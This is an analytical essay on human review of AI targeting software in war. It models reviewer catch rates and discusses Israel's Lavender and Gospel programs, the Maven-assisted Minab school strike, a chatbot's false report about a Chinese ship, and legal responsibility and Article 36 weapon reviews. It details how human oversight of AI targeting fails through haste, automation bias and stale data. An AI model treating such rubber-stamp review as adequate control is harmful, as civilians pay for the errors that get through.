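A simple calculation shows how much the quality of the review matters. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a program nominates 1,000 targets and 10 percent of them are wrong. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of wrong nominations that the reviewer rejects. The number of wrong strikes is then:

1,000 × 0.10 × (1 − *c*)

If the machine recommends 100 wrong strikes, a hurried reviewer who catches 20% of them lets 80 through, while a careful reviewer who catches 90% lets 10 through. Both reviewers satisfy a rule that a human must approve every strike.

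At 20 seconds each, 1,000 reviews take 5.6 person-hours, while careful reviews of ten minutes each take 167. The careful reviews therefore take about 161 extra hours and prevent 70 wrong strikes, or 2.3 hours per strike prevented. This assumes that the extra time produces the higher catch rate, which it will do only if the reviewer has something useful to examine.

A review time as short as twenty seconds is worth considering. Early press reports said Israeli officers had only seconds to review suggestions from a program called Lavender, although Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably incorrect.

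Reviewers also reject correct nominations. If *r* is the share they reject, 900 × *r* of the 900 correct nominations are lost. For comparison, the table also shows results with no review and with a reviewer who tosses a coin.

| Review | Catch rate (*c*) | Good targets rejected (*r*) | Wrong strikes | Good targets lost | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 10% |
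| **20 seconds** | 0.2 | 0.02 | 80 | 18 | 8.3% |
| **Ten minutes** | 0.9 | 0.05 | 10 | 45 | 1.2% |
| **Coin toss** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 450 | 10% |

The coin toss halves the number of wrong strikes, but only because it halves the total number of strikes. Each remaining strike is as likely to be wrong as before. A reviewer adds judgment only to the extent that *c* exceeds *r*.

If the careful reviewer rejects 45 genuine depots, the enemy can keep firing rockets from them, and some of those rockets may kill civilians in the port city. But rejecting a genuine depot is easier to correct than bombing a grain store, which the staff cannot undo. They can send a rejected depot back for more checks and bomb it the next day, unless the enemy has moved the rockets.

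Smaller teams make the time problem worse. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, report that a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people for targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. Divided among 2,000 people, 167 hours of review would take five minutes each, but among 20 it would take more than eight hours each, a full working day. The staff cuts that make the software attractive can therefore remove the people who would have checked its output.

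### When the reviewer sees only what the machine saw

More time does not help much if the reviewer has the wrong evidence. Suppose the program mistakes a grain store for a military depot because trucks visit it at night, and shows the officer the video of the trucks. A real depot would produce the same video, so the officer could not tell the two apart from it, whether they studied it for twenty seconds or ten minutes.

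If nothing on the screen distinguishes a grain store from a depot, the officer cannot reject one more often than the other. The rate at which the officer catches such errors, *c*, must therefore equal the rate at which the officer rejects good targets, *r*. An officer who approves 95 percent of genuine depots will also approve 95 percent of the grain stores that look like them, and will catch only 5 percent of these mistakes.

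Some errors are easier to see because the machine misread good data. If it labels a tree's shadow as a rocket launcher, a person looking at the same image could notice immediately. The sonar operators in Smith's study could inspect the sonar image itself, which may be one reason they caught most of the false alarms.

Suppose 40 percent of the program's errors are visible in this way and the careful officer catches 90 percent of them. The other 60 percent look just like genuine targets, so the officer catches only 5 percent of those. Overall, the officer catches 39 percent of the errors (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39). The ten-minute review then lets through 61 of every 100 wrong strikes instead of 10. To catch more, the officer needs a fact that the program did not have, such as the name of the farmer who owns the building.

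### Comparing the total with an autonomous weapon

Suppose the same coalition has an autonomous drone that is also wrong 10 percent of the time, and uses it for only 20 strikes, with no human approval. The expected number of wrong strikes is two. The decision-support program causes 80 with the hurried reviewer and 10 with the careful one, even though a person approves every attack.

A drone strike is still the most likely to be wrong, at one in ten, compared with about one in twelve after the hurried review and one in 87 after the careful one. But the coalition would have to use the drone 100 times to match the careful reviewer's 10 wrong strikes, and 800 times to match the hurried reviewer's 80. For limiting total harm, how often a government uses a system can therefore matter more than whether the system itself fires the weapon.

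Supporters of strict rules for autonomous weapons could object that these weapons may be rare because the rules are strict. Without those rules, a coalition might use autonomous drones thousands of times, with nobody to reject even the obvious errors. That is a good reason to keep the strict rules, but not a reason to expect little harm from a program that already produces a thousand nominations.

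The comparison also assumes that each wrong strike does the same damage. One mistaken attack on a crowded apartment block could be worse than ten on empty sheds, so a government would need to consider the likely harm from each error as well as how many there are.

### Ways to catch more errors

Those who defend requiring a human to fire the weapon can reply that if human review catches few of the machine's errors, it should be improved rather than abandoned. The evidence partly supports them.

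Training is one possible remedy. The cadets resisted bad advice better than civilians of the same age, although Kahn and colleagues cannot prove that the cadets' training was the cause. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* suggests that even a simple warning can help. One of its experiments compared people who learned how often an AI was wrong with people who learned how often it was right. An armed force could easily show the error rate on the screen if it had measured it.

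Better displays could make officers think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation first, or showing the AI's recommendation only when the person asks for it. Similar methods reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, a very different task from making decisions in war. For warehouse 14, the officer could look at the evidence and record a judgment before learning that the program had scored it 0.93. But the officer would then have to do some of the work the program was supposed to save.

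Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that on-screen explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are simplistic or demand too much mental effort. The most effective designs prompt people to verify the output independently.

A second reviewer could help. If two officers work independently and each catches half the errors, together they catch 75 percent, because only a quarter of the errors get past both. But if either can veto a strike, they will also reject more valid targets. Two officers who watch the same video are also not truly independent, because whatever fools one will probably fool the other. It would be better to give the second officer a different source of information and hide the first officer's answer until the second has decided.

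The armed force could also improve the program. If testing cut its error rate from 10 to 2 percent, the hurried reviewer would let through 16 wrong strikes instead of 80 in the same review time. The catch rate might fall as officers came to trust the program more, but even with no review there would be only 20 wrong strikes. This counts against the exemption, which requires less testing of the program because a human will check its work. Holbrook and colleagues add that an error rate can be hard to establish in war, for example when a military counts everyone it kills as a combatant unless someone proves otherwise.

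Before a war, an armed force can at least test how well its reviewers catch errors. The test that mixes milk tankers in with rocket trucks would also work for a target list if officers reviewed the list at the pace they expect in combat. If testers also counted the good targets that officers rejected, they would have both *c* and *r*. Smith and colleagues measured much the same two rates in their 36 sonar operators, testing each several times over about 24 hours.

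## What happened in Gaza and in the Iran war

Nobody outside the Israeli and US armed forces knows how many bad target nominations their officers rejected in Gaza and Iran, and the armed forces may not know either. Most of the public evidence comes from journalists quoting anonymous sources. It is still the best guide to how human control over the decision to fire works in war, because a person made the final decision in the best-documented cases.

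### Lists of buildings and lists of men in Gaza

The Israeli air force ran out of targets in Gaza during the wars of 2014 and 2021. Analysts had been finding about 50 a year, according to Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023. In 2019 the military set up a target division with hundreds of staff, which uses a program called the Gospel. The program searches surveillance data for buildings, equipment and people that resemble known enemy targets and recommends them to an analyst. The analyst decides whether to pass them on to forces in the field.

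Kohavi said that the division produced 100 targets a day in the eleven-day war of May 2021, and that the military attacked half of them. By another count, only about 200 of the 1,500 targets Israel struck in that war came from the Gospel. If both figures are right, much of the division's output came from its staff and its other tools. In the war that began in October 2023, the division had identified more than 12,000 targets by early November, and in December the military said it was striking as many as 250 a day. NPR could not establish how many of those came from the Gospel.

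A second program, Lavender, identified people as potential targets. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the testimony of six unnamed intelligence officers, which they also shared with The Guardian. By the officers' account, Lavender at one point listed 37,000 Palestinian men whom it linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The military approved its broad use after a sample check found the list 90 percent accurate. One officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each target, handling dozens a day, and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

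If that sample was representative, about 3,700 of the men did not belong on the list. The military did not attack everyone listed, so this is not a count of wrongful deaths. The published accounts also leave out how Lavender reached its conclusions, so outsiders cannot judge what "accurate" meant.

The Israeli military rejects much of this. It denies using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces may attack. It says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition of a target and the military's additional restrictions.

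Both accounts could be partly true, since the military describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did under pressure. Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports of reviews lasting seconds. Records of how long each review took and what the analyst opened would do much to settle the matter, but the military has not released any.

Lavender counts as decision support, and is therefore exempt, whether an analyst spends a day or 20 seconds on each man.

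The length of the list did not make hurried reviews necessary. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it takes about 6,200 hours, which a hundred officers could finish in eight working days. The sources described pressure for more targets and a reluctance to spend time on junior militants. One, who defended the use of Lavender, said that for such men "you're willing to take the margin of error of using artificial intelligence".

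People also set the rules about whom to bomb and where. An official who had worked on earlier Gaza operations told The Guardian that the military had not previously targeted the homes of junior Hamas members, but now attacked the houses of suspected operatives regardless of rank. Two of the six officers said the military usually struck low-ranking men with unguided bombs, which destroyed whole houses and killed everyone inside. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly tracked suspects until they went home. Under those rules, many families would have died even if the list had been perfectly accurate.

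The Gospel itself had at least one fault. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank that studied the 2021 war, found that the program lacked data on what was not a target, because the military had discarded intelligence that analysts had examined and rejected. A program trained this way gets many examples of depots but few of the grain stores that people once mistook for depots. The institute's vice president hoped that the military had since fixed the problem.

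### Maven on the first day of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and 13,000 within a month (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The US military planned its strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. In earlier wars, staff needed hours to draw up a list of proposed targets and check it against the aims of the operation. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*).

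Maven may not have found a thousand targets by itself. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day. Many fixed sites were probably already on a list that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had built over decades. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the military's AI mostly helps identify unknown or moving targets.

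Reports also differ about what Claude, the Anthropic language model then part of Maven, did. Military Times reports that it ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Albergotti reports that it scanned and summarised documents and was far from able to make targeting decisions. If Military Times is right, officers received a written case for each strike, and an officer with little time might check only that it read well instead of judging independently whether the strike was legal.

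Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, has insisted that humans made the final decisions. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack anything. On this point, the exemption's condition seems to have been met, including in the Minab school strike, the worst known mistake of the war.

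### How a school stayed on the target list

On the first morning of the war, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports two missiles, while Just Security describes three impacts, the second of which hit a prayer room where the principal had reportedly moved pupils after the first.

Sources give different death tolls for the Minab school strikes. In April the prosecutor in Minab counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, and UN investigators later cited that figure, according to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) lists the other victims as 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. The Los Angeles Times puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media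 reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, while Iran's mission to the UN gives 168 for children and teachers together, according to Tehran Times' *Iran urges world to remember children killed in Minab school strikes*. The count of 156 is the most detailed and is lower than Iran's early figures.

The school building was once inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, shows that a wall separating the school from the compound was built between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had its own website. In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed and recorded the changes, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military.

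Before the war, staff fed the Minab site into Maven along with other potential targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. In a July letter to the defence secretary, Senator Kaine's office (2026) objected that the school had been on the department's "lists of verified targets".

Several people could still have stopped the strike. Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders approved the strikes after bypassing database warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of Cohen's sources gave the reason as "expediency". Reviewers would normally also have checked each target again in the last day or two before the strike. But Albergotti points out that they would have had little reason to doubt the record unless they compared new satellite images with old ones.

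The military had also lost most of the staff whose job was to protect civilians. Their teams helped commanders check that targets were military and compiled lists of places not to strike, including schools, according to Michigan Public (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the teams by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No one on that team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the mistake.

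### What people blame for the strike

Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing told Albergotti that humans were to blame. They said analysts had missed subtle changes in the images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can process much more information, and that even an internet search might have prevented the disaster.

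In a September Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation gave a longer list of causes. They agreed that the intelligence was out of date, but also cited the rush to finalise targets, staff cuts and excessive reliance on Maven. Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why.

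Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. But they added that users often come to rely on tools like Maven for things the contract does not promise.

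These accounts can be reconciled. People created the false record, and as far as anyone has shown, Maven handled it as designed. Nobody caught the error partly because staff relied on Maven. They made an error of omission, taking the lack of a warning from the software as a sign that the data were sound. Military Times cites defence department data showing that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time. Testing that accuracy would not have revealed this problem, because the building in Minab was a known site with the wrong label.

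A stricter rule could have helped here. Before the United States fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, the directive requires officials to verify that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings or incoming data that could make it fail. The directive does not cover decision-support software such as Maven, so it did not require anyone to ask what happens when a record is ten years old. A good answer would not have corrected the database, but the staff at Central Command could have learned from it that they had to check the dates themselves.

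Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, looks for anything that would disqualify it, and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. The speed of the change suggests that Palantir could have built it before the war. The function also gives staff more reason to trust a target when Maven flags no problems, which is dangerous if the decisive note is again in a system that Maven cannot read.

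### An inquiry that nobody has published

The Pentagon announced a formal investigation in March and assigned it to a general from outside Central Command. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has kept it since. A US official told Cohen that the command needed to examine the matter further because the failures went back years and involved multiple layers of possible missteps. In testimony to the House of Representatives in May, Cooper linked the explosion to a US attack, ABC Color reports, but the government has not publicly accepted responsibility. In July, President Trump said old intelligence or a mistake might have led to the strike, but he doubted a report could be conclusive. The findings were still unpublished in late November.

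In September, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to attribute the strike to the United States and to consider it a war crime. They wrote that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

Secrecy has also made it harder for the military to learn from the strike. After a notable attack, analysts usually assess the damage in three stages, and in the last stage they study all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this last stage for Minab by early July, although a US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. The same sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, while other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran.

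### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, an intelligence report warned the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept it. The report was false, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in a September article for CNN, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

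An analyst in a special operations command put information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, and circulated it. Aircraft were already in the air and an armed team was preparing to board when officials looked more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced the report, and called off the operation.

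CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

This is the best wartime evidence for people who trust human judgment. The officials had a frightening report in the proper format and forces ready to act, but they checked the report and found the mistake before anyone was hurt. They had advantages that the reviewers of Iranian targets lacked: they were considering one ship instead of a thousand targets, and the risk of a confrontation with China gave them an obvious reason to be careful. They also examined how the report was produced, not just its conclusion.

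But the check came very late, after the analyst and the commanders who first acted on the report had missed the error. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. This near miss is known because somebody caught the error, so it cannot show how often such errors go unnoticed.

Rules for autonomous weapons have almost no bearing on the incident, because the chatbot did not choose a target or control a weapon. It may have been an ordinary office tool. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that officials told CNN the government has no single standard for checking information produced by AI. A label stating that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have prompted the closer look days earlier. Instead, the second use of AI made the chatbot's guess look like the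 kind of document commanders are used to trusting.

### Which faults would have arisen without AI

Most of the faults in these cases could also have occurred with paper files, but the software often spread them faster or further.

| Fault | Case | Without AI? | What the software changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old record of a site** | Minab | Yes | Moved the record quickly onto the first day's list |
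| **Haste** | Minab and Gaza | Yes | Made a much faster pace possible |
| **Permissive rules on whom to bomb, and where** | Gaza | Yes | Supplied enough names to apply the rules widely |
| **Too few civilian-protection staff** | Minab | Yes | Nothing directly |
| **Training data with few innocent buildings** | Gaza | No | Made false matches more likely |
| **Belief that the software would flag old data** | Minab | No | Gave staff a reason to skip their own check |
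| **Misidentified cargo** | Chinese ship | Not this error, but similar ones | Produced a false finding from real intelligence |
| **Guess presented as normal intelligence** | Chinese ship | Possibly, but less easily | Wrote it up in the official format |

Several of these have precedents that did not involve modern AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and inspectors who searched it found none. A US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021 after people misidentified the target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, described targeting as a career field that had withered over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. He saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify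 its intelligence.

Better databases, more staff and tighter rules of engagement would probably have saved more lives than rules for AI, both at Minab and in the bombing of family homes in Gaza. A defender of the exemption could conclude that rules for AI are the wrong remedy, but this does not justify lighter rules for the software, because the software removes a limit on the harm that a bad record or a permissive rule can do. A commander who can approve only fifty targets a year has to choose them carefully, whatever the rules allow, and that scarcity ends once a program can propose thousands.

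The United States also ran short of targets in Iran. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted, though the war continued. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Software that measures success by the number of targets it produces could not have corrected that mistake.

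None of this establishes whether AI made mistaken strikes more or less common. One known strike on a school among more than 1,000 targets would be a very low error rate if investigators had examined all the others. But the UN mission examined only two strikes, Minab and an attack in the city of Lamerd that killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides. He added that militaries' AI tools lack features that prevent civilian harm because militaries rarely ask for them.

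## Whether a human trigger keeps someone answerable

Humans made the final decisions in the US campaign against Iran, yet nine months after missiles hit the school in Minab, the US government had not publicly accepted responsibility. Defenders of the human trigger argue that it keeps someone answerable for every strike. "Answerable" could mean that the state owes the victims something, that a court can convict a commander or an operator, or that somebody deserves moral blame. Each of these has different conditions, and having a person approve the strike helps meet some conditions more than others.

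### What each kind of responsibility requires

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict that violates the law of armed conflict must pay compensation if the case demands it. Nobody has to name the soldier at fault or prove that the state meant to break the law. But there must be a violation, and there may not be one if attackers took every feasible precaution and still hit the wrong building. These rules apply whether a soldier approves a target proposed by a program or sends out an autonomous drone.

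An operator's criminal responsibility depends on their state of mind. Bo (2026) explains in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* that an attack is a war crime if someone wilfully directs it at civilians or civilian objects, or launches it indiscriminately. Failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but a gross failure can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and accepting it. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated recklessness as enough for attacks on civilians, while the statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge. Negligence, where a person should have seen the risk but didn't, is not enough under either, though an army can punish a soldier for neglecting a duty.

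Commanders can be guilty of a war crime by ordering it, or through *command responsibility*, which covers superiors who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Article 86 of the protocol applies it to superiors who knew of a breach, or had information that should have let them conclude one was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures within their power. It is easier to prove that a commander had such information than that an operator meant to hit civilians. But at the International Criminal Court, command responsibility applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and an honest mistake is usually not a crime.

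Whether people are morally to blame depends on what they knew or should have found out, and on whether they had a real chance to act differently. Someone can be to blame even if prosecutors will never charge them, such as an official who cut the staff responsible for checking targets.

### A wrong nomination approved in forty seconds

Imagine that the program watching the valley gives a building a score of 0.93 and nominates it as a rocket depot. An analyst with ninety nominations to clear in an hour watches the video of trucks for forty seconds and passes the nomination to the commander, who approves it. A pilot then bombs the building, which is actually a grain store, and kills eleven farm workers.

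Investigators then learn that an office down the corridor kept a register of grain stores, which nobody consulted. They also learn that the developers had noted in a test report that the program confused grain stores with depots at harvest time, and that the commander had set the pace of ninety an hour.

| Who | Best reason to hold them responsible | Where the case may fail |
|---|---|---|
| **State** | Someone could easily have checked the register | The state holds most of the evidence |
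| **Analyst** | Approved the building after forty seconds | Honestly believed it was a depot |
| **Commander** | Set a pace that left no time for proper checks | May not have known about the harvest problem |
| **Pilot** | Dropped the bomb | Had no reason to doubt the target |
| **Developers** | Knew about the harvest problem | Reported it, and did not choose the target |

The case against the state is the strongest, because checking the register was feasible. The analyst probably committed no war crime. That would change if a colleague had mentioned that the trucks were carrying grain and the analyst had approved the building anyway, because the analyst would then have knowingly accepted a specific risk.

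An analyst who knows only that one in ten of the program's nominations is wrong could still reasonably think that this building was probably a depot. But if the errors are independent, the chance that all ninety nominations are right is 0.9^90, or less than one in 10,000. Whoever designed the process could therefore be almost certain that it would send some wrong targets forward unless the reviewers caught them. Criminal trials usually concern a particular attack, so it would be hard to convict anyone based on that near certainty. It is a much better basis for moral blame, which falls more on the commander than on the analyst.

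The commander's legal position depends on whether they had read the test report. If they had, and kept the same pace through the harvest, they could face a serious charge of knowingly launching attacks without verifying the targets. If they never received it, they could truthfully say that nobody had passed on the warning. The analyst may be the easiest person to punish, through military discipline, because the forty seconds are on record and neglect of duty does not require intent.

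Bo takes a tougher view of Minab, arguing that the failure to verify the school was so apparent, and the result so foreseeable, that those responsible could hardly deny having intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. Her conclusion seems too hasty for staff who simply trusted the database, since people cannot consciously accept a risk they have not noticed. It fits better with later reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, because someone who sees such a warning and carries on knows about the risk.

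Bo also discusses people missing from the table, the military planners who choose which datasets a targeting platform uses. She argues that failing to make sure the data are recent enough would itself violate the duty to take precautions. If so, someone who configured the software months earlier could be partly responsible for a strike.

### Too little blame, or blame for the wrong person

The grain store illustrates what philosophers call a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which nobody meets the conditions for blame. Their argument that such gaps exist is mostly about machines that act on their own. The commander cannot predict what such a machine will do, the programmer cannot control it once it has learned from experience, and punishing it makes no sense.

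Decision-support software should leave a smaller gap than autonomous weapons do, because a person chooses the target, but Blanchard and Bruun expect two of the same problems to recur. The first is the "black box". If nobody can explain why the program produced a score of 0.93, it is difficult to judge whether the analyst was right to trust the score. The second is the problem of "many hands", in which a result reflects decisions by many people at different times. The developers knew about the harvest problem, people in the office down the corridor knew where the grain was, and the analyst knew how short the check had been. Together they knew enough to prevent the strike, but a criminal court can't convict any one of them on the basis of their combined knowledge.

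An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, illustrates the opposite danger, that the person who approves a strike takes the blame for a system they could not question. A commander receives a recommendation from an ally's AI model, with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal adviser has thirty. The ally's intelligence staff, whom the commander has never met, spent sixteen hours building the case. The commander doesn't know whether to apply the ally's standard or Australia's, improvises a few questions over the radio, and authorises the strike. The strike goes well, but the commander thinks about it for six months.

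According to the article, the commander is responsible for recommendations "they neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit". The author points out that the commander can refuse a recommendation, which is a reason not to excuse everyone who approves a bad target. But if the commander refuses every recommendation that can't be checked in ninety seconds, the force loses most of the speed it bought the software for, and its leaders may soon want to replace the commander.

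Both worries can come true after the same strike. A court might acquit the analyst who approved the grain store, for lack of intent, while the army ends the analyst's career and attributes the strike to human error. The exemption makes this more likely because it relies on the person at the final step as the main safeguard. If a strike goes wrong, that person is the obvious one to blame, even if someone else set the pace, chose the data or failed to pass on the warning in a test report.

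### Faulty intelligence is an old problem

Defenders of the exemption can fairly reply that commanders have always relied on informants who lie, maps that are wrong and advisers who are overconfident. The law already deals with this by judging commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of a charge of devastating northern Norway, though it convicted him of other charges. He had ordered the destruction because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. The threat turned out to be much smaller than he had feared, but the judges found that he had made an honest judgment on the facts as they appeared to him.

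The law extends some of the same tolerance to machines. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that people may rely on automated tools, within limits, to support the judgments the law requires of them. AI also did not create most of this gap. The grain store case would have ended much the same way if a tired human analyst had written the nomination instead of the program, because the second analyst would still have believed it and the commander would still have set too fast a pace.

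But software differs from a human adviser in ways that matter to an investigation. A commander can ask an adviser how they know something, and the adviser may admit to guessing. An investigator can put the adviser under oath and prosecute them for lying. A commander also learns over the years which advisers to trust, but a supplier can update a program overnight and change the errors it makes. A faulty program may also mislead every headquarters that uses it, while a bad adviser misleads only one.

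The defenders are therefore right that the law needs no new principle to cover bad advice from a machine. But to apply the existing one, a court has to decide whether relying on the program was reasonable, and it can do that only if someone tested the program and kept the results. Under the exemption, this software has to undergo less testing, so a court may have less evidence.

### Does advisory software need a weapon review?

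A weapon review could supply some of that evidence. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies while a state is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting the new item, so the review comes before anyone relies on it in war. A reviewer can approve the item, reject it or set conditions on its use.

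The protocol does not define the three terms. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, gives their usual modern interpretations. A *weapon* is an instrument that people can use to carry out an attack. A *means of warfare* is equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of the force that owns it. A *method of warfare* is the general way a force uses its weapons or means, such as bombing from high altitude.

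On these definitions, Buchan concludes that Israel's Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy? programs are means of warfare even though humans make the final decisions, because the programs help people identify or locate targets. Programs that map terrain or help a ship navigate would not count. The ICRC reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning, according to Blanchard and Bruun. It regards decision support built into a weapon platform as a means of warfare, and software that influences how a force uses its weapons as a method of warfare.

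One objection is that these definitions could cover almost anything, including the maps that targeting staff use and the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo, which may have been an ordinary office tool. Blanchard and Bruun consider it unclear how far the duty extends to decision support, and note that states have not addressed the question systematically. Some experts would rather avoid arguing over definitions. A post published by the ICRC (2022) proposes reviewing "technologies of warfare" instead of only weapons. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja favour asking what a system does and whether international law regulates that function. Under that test, a program that nominates people for attack would clearly need a review, while one that schedules truck repairs probably would not.

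If targeting software is a means or method of warfare, the more than 170 states that have joined the protocol must review it before use, whoever fires the weapon. A state could still exempt the software from other strict rules, but not from this review. If the software is neither, a state can adopt it without legal review, and the first lawyer to consider its output may have only thirty seconds to advise on a strike.

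Buchan writes that the United States, which has not joined the protocol, reviews weapons and weapon systems as a matter of policy, but not means and methods of warfare more generally. Under that policy, the software needs a review only if it is an integral part of a weapon system. Buchan considers Israel's Iron Dome air-defence system, including its software, a single weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from identifying a rocket to shooting it down. An officer who approves each target breaks that chain, so the human trigger can exempt the targeting software from the American legal review as well as the senior review under the directive.

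Israel has not joined either, although it carries out reviews and recommends them. Buchan thinks all states have a narrower duty to review new weapons, means and methods before using them in war. He derives this duty from their obligation under the Geneva Conventions to ensure respect for the law of armed conflict.

Even a clear duty to review such programs would not guarantee much. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons, and those that do usually keep the results secret. A program can also pass its review and do harm afterwards. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, think Lavender and Gospel could in principle have met the formal criteria, and that the problem was how Israel used them, especially the speed and the number of targets.

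Software also changes after a review. Assaad and Dorsey think Project Maven's move from video analysis to targeting calls for a new review. Buchan would require one after any material change, but not continuous review. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not require a new review. Retraining the depot-finding program for another country probably should count as a material change, since farms and warehouses look different there.

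A review may help most in assigning responsibility by establishing who knew what. If a reviewer had read the developers' test report and required analysts to check the register of grain stores during the harvest, the commander could not have claimed ignorance. The analyst would have had a clear instruction to follow, and could have cited it when objecting to the pace of ninety an hour.

### The strike in Iraq that nobody could trace

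On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan killed three people. Later that month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that the military had used computer vision to help find targets. One strike, on a parked car in Iraq, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The military later sent the family a letter of condolence, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation with The Independent.

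When the reporters asked whether AI had contributed to the mistake, a military spokesperson said that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described. The second answer undermines the first, because finding no sign of AI means very little if the records can't show whether staff used it.

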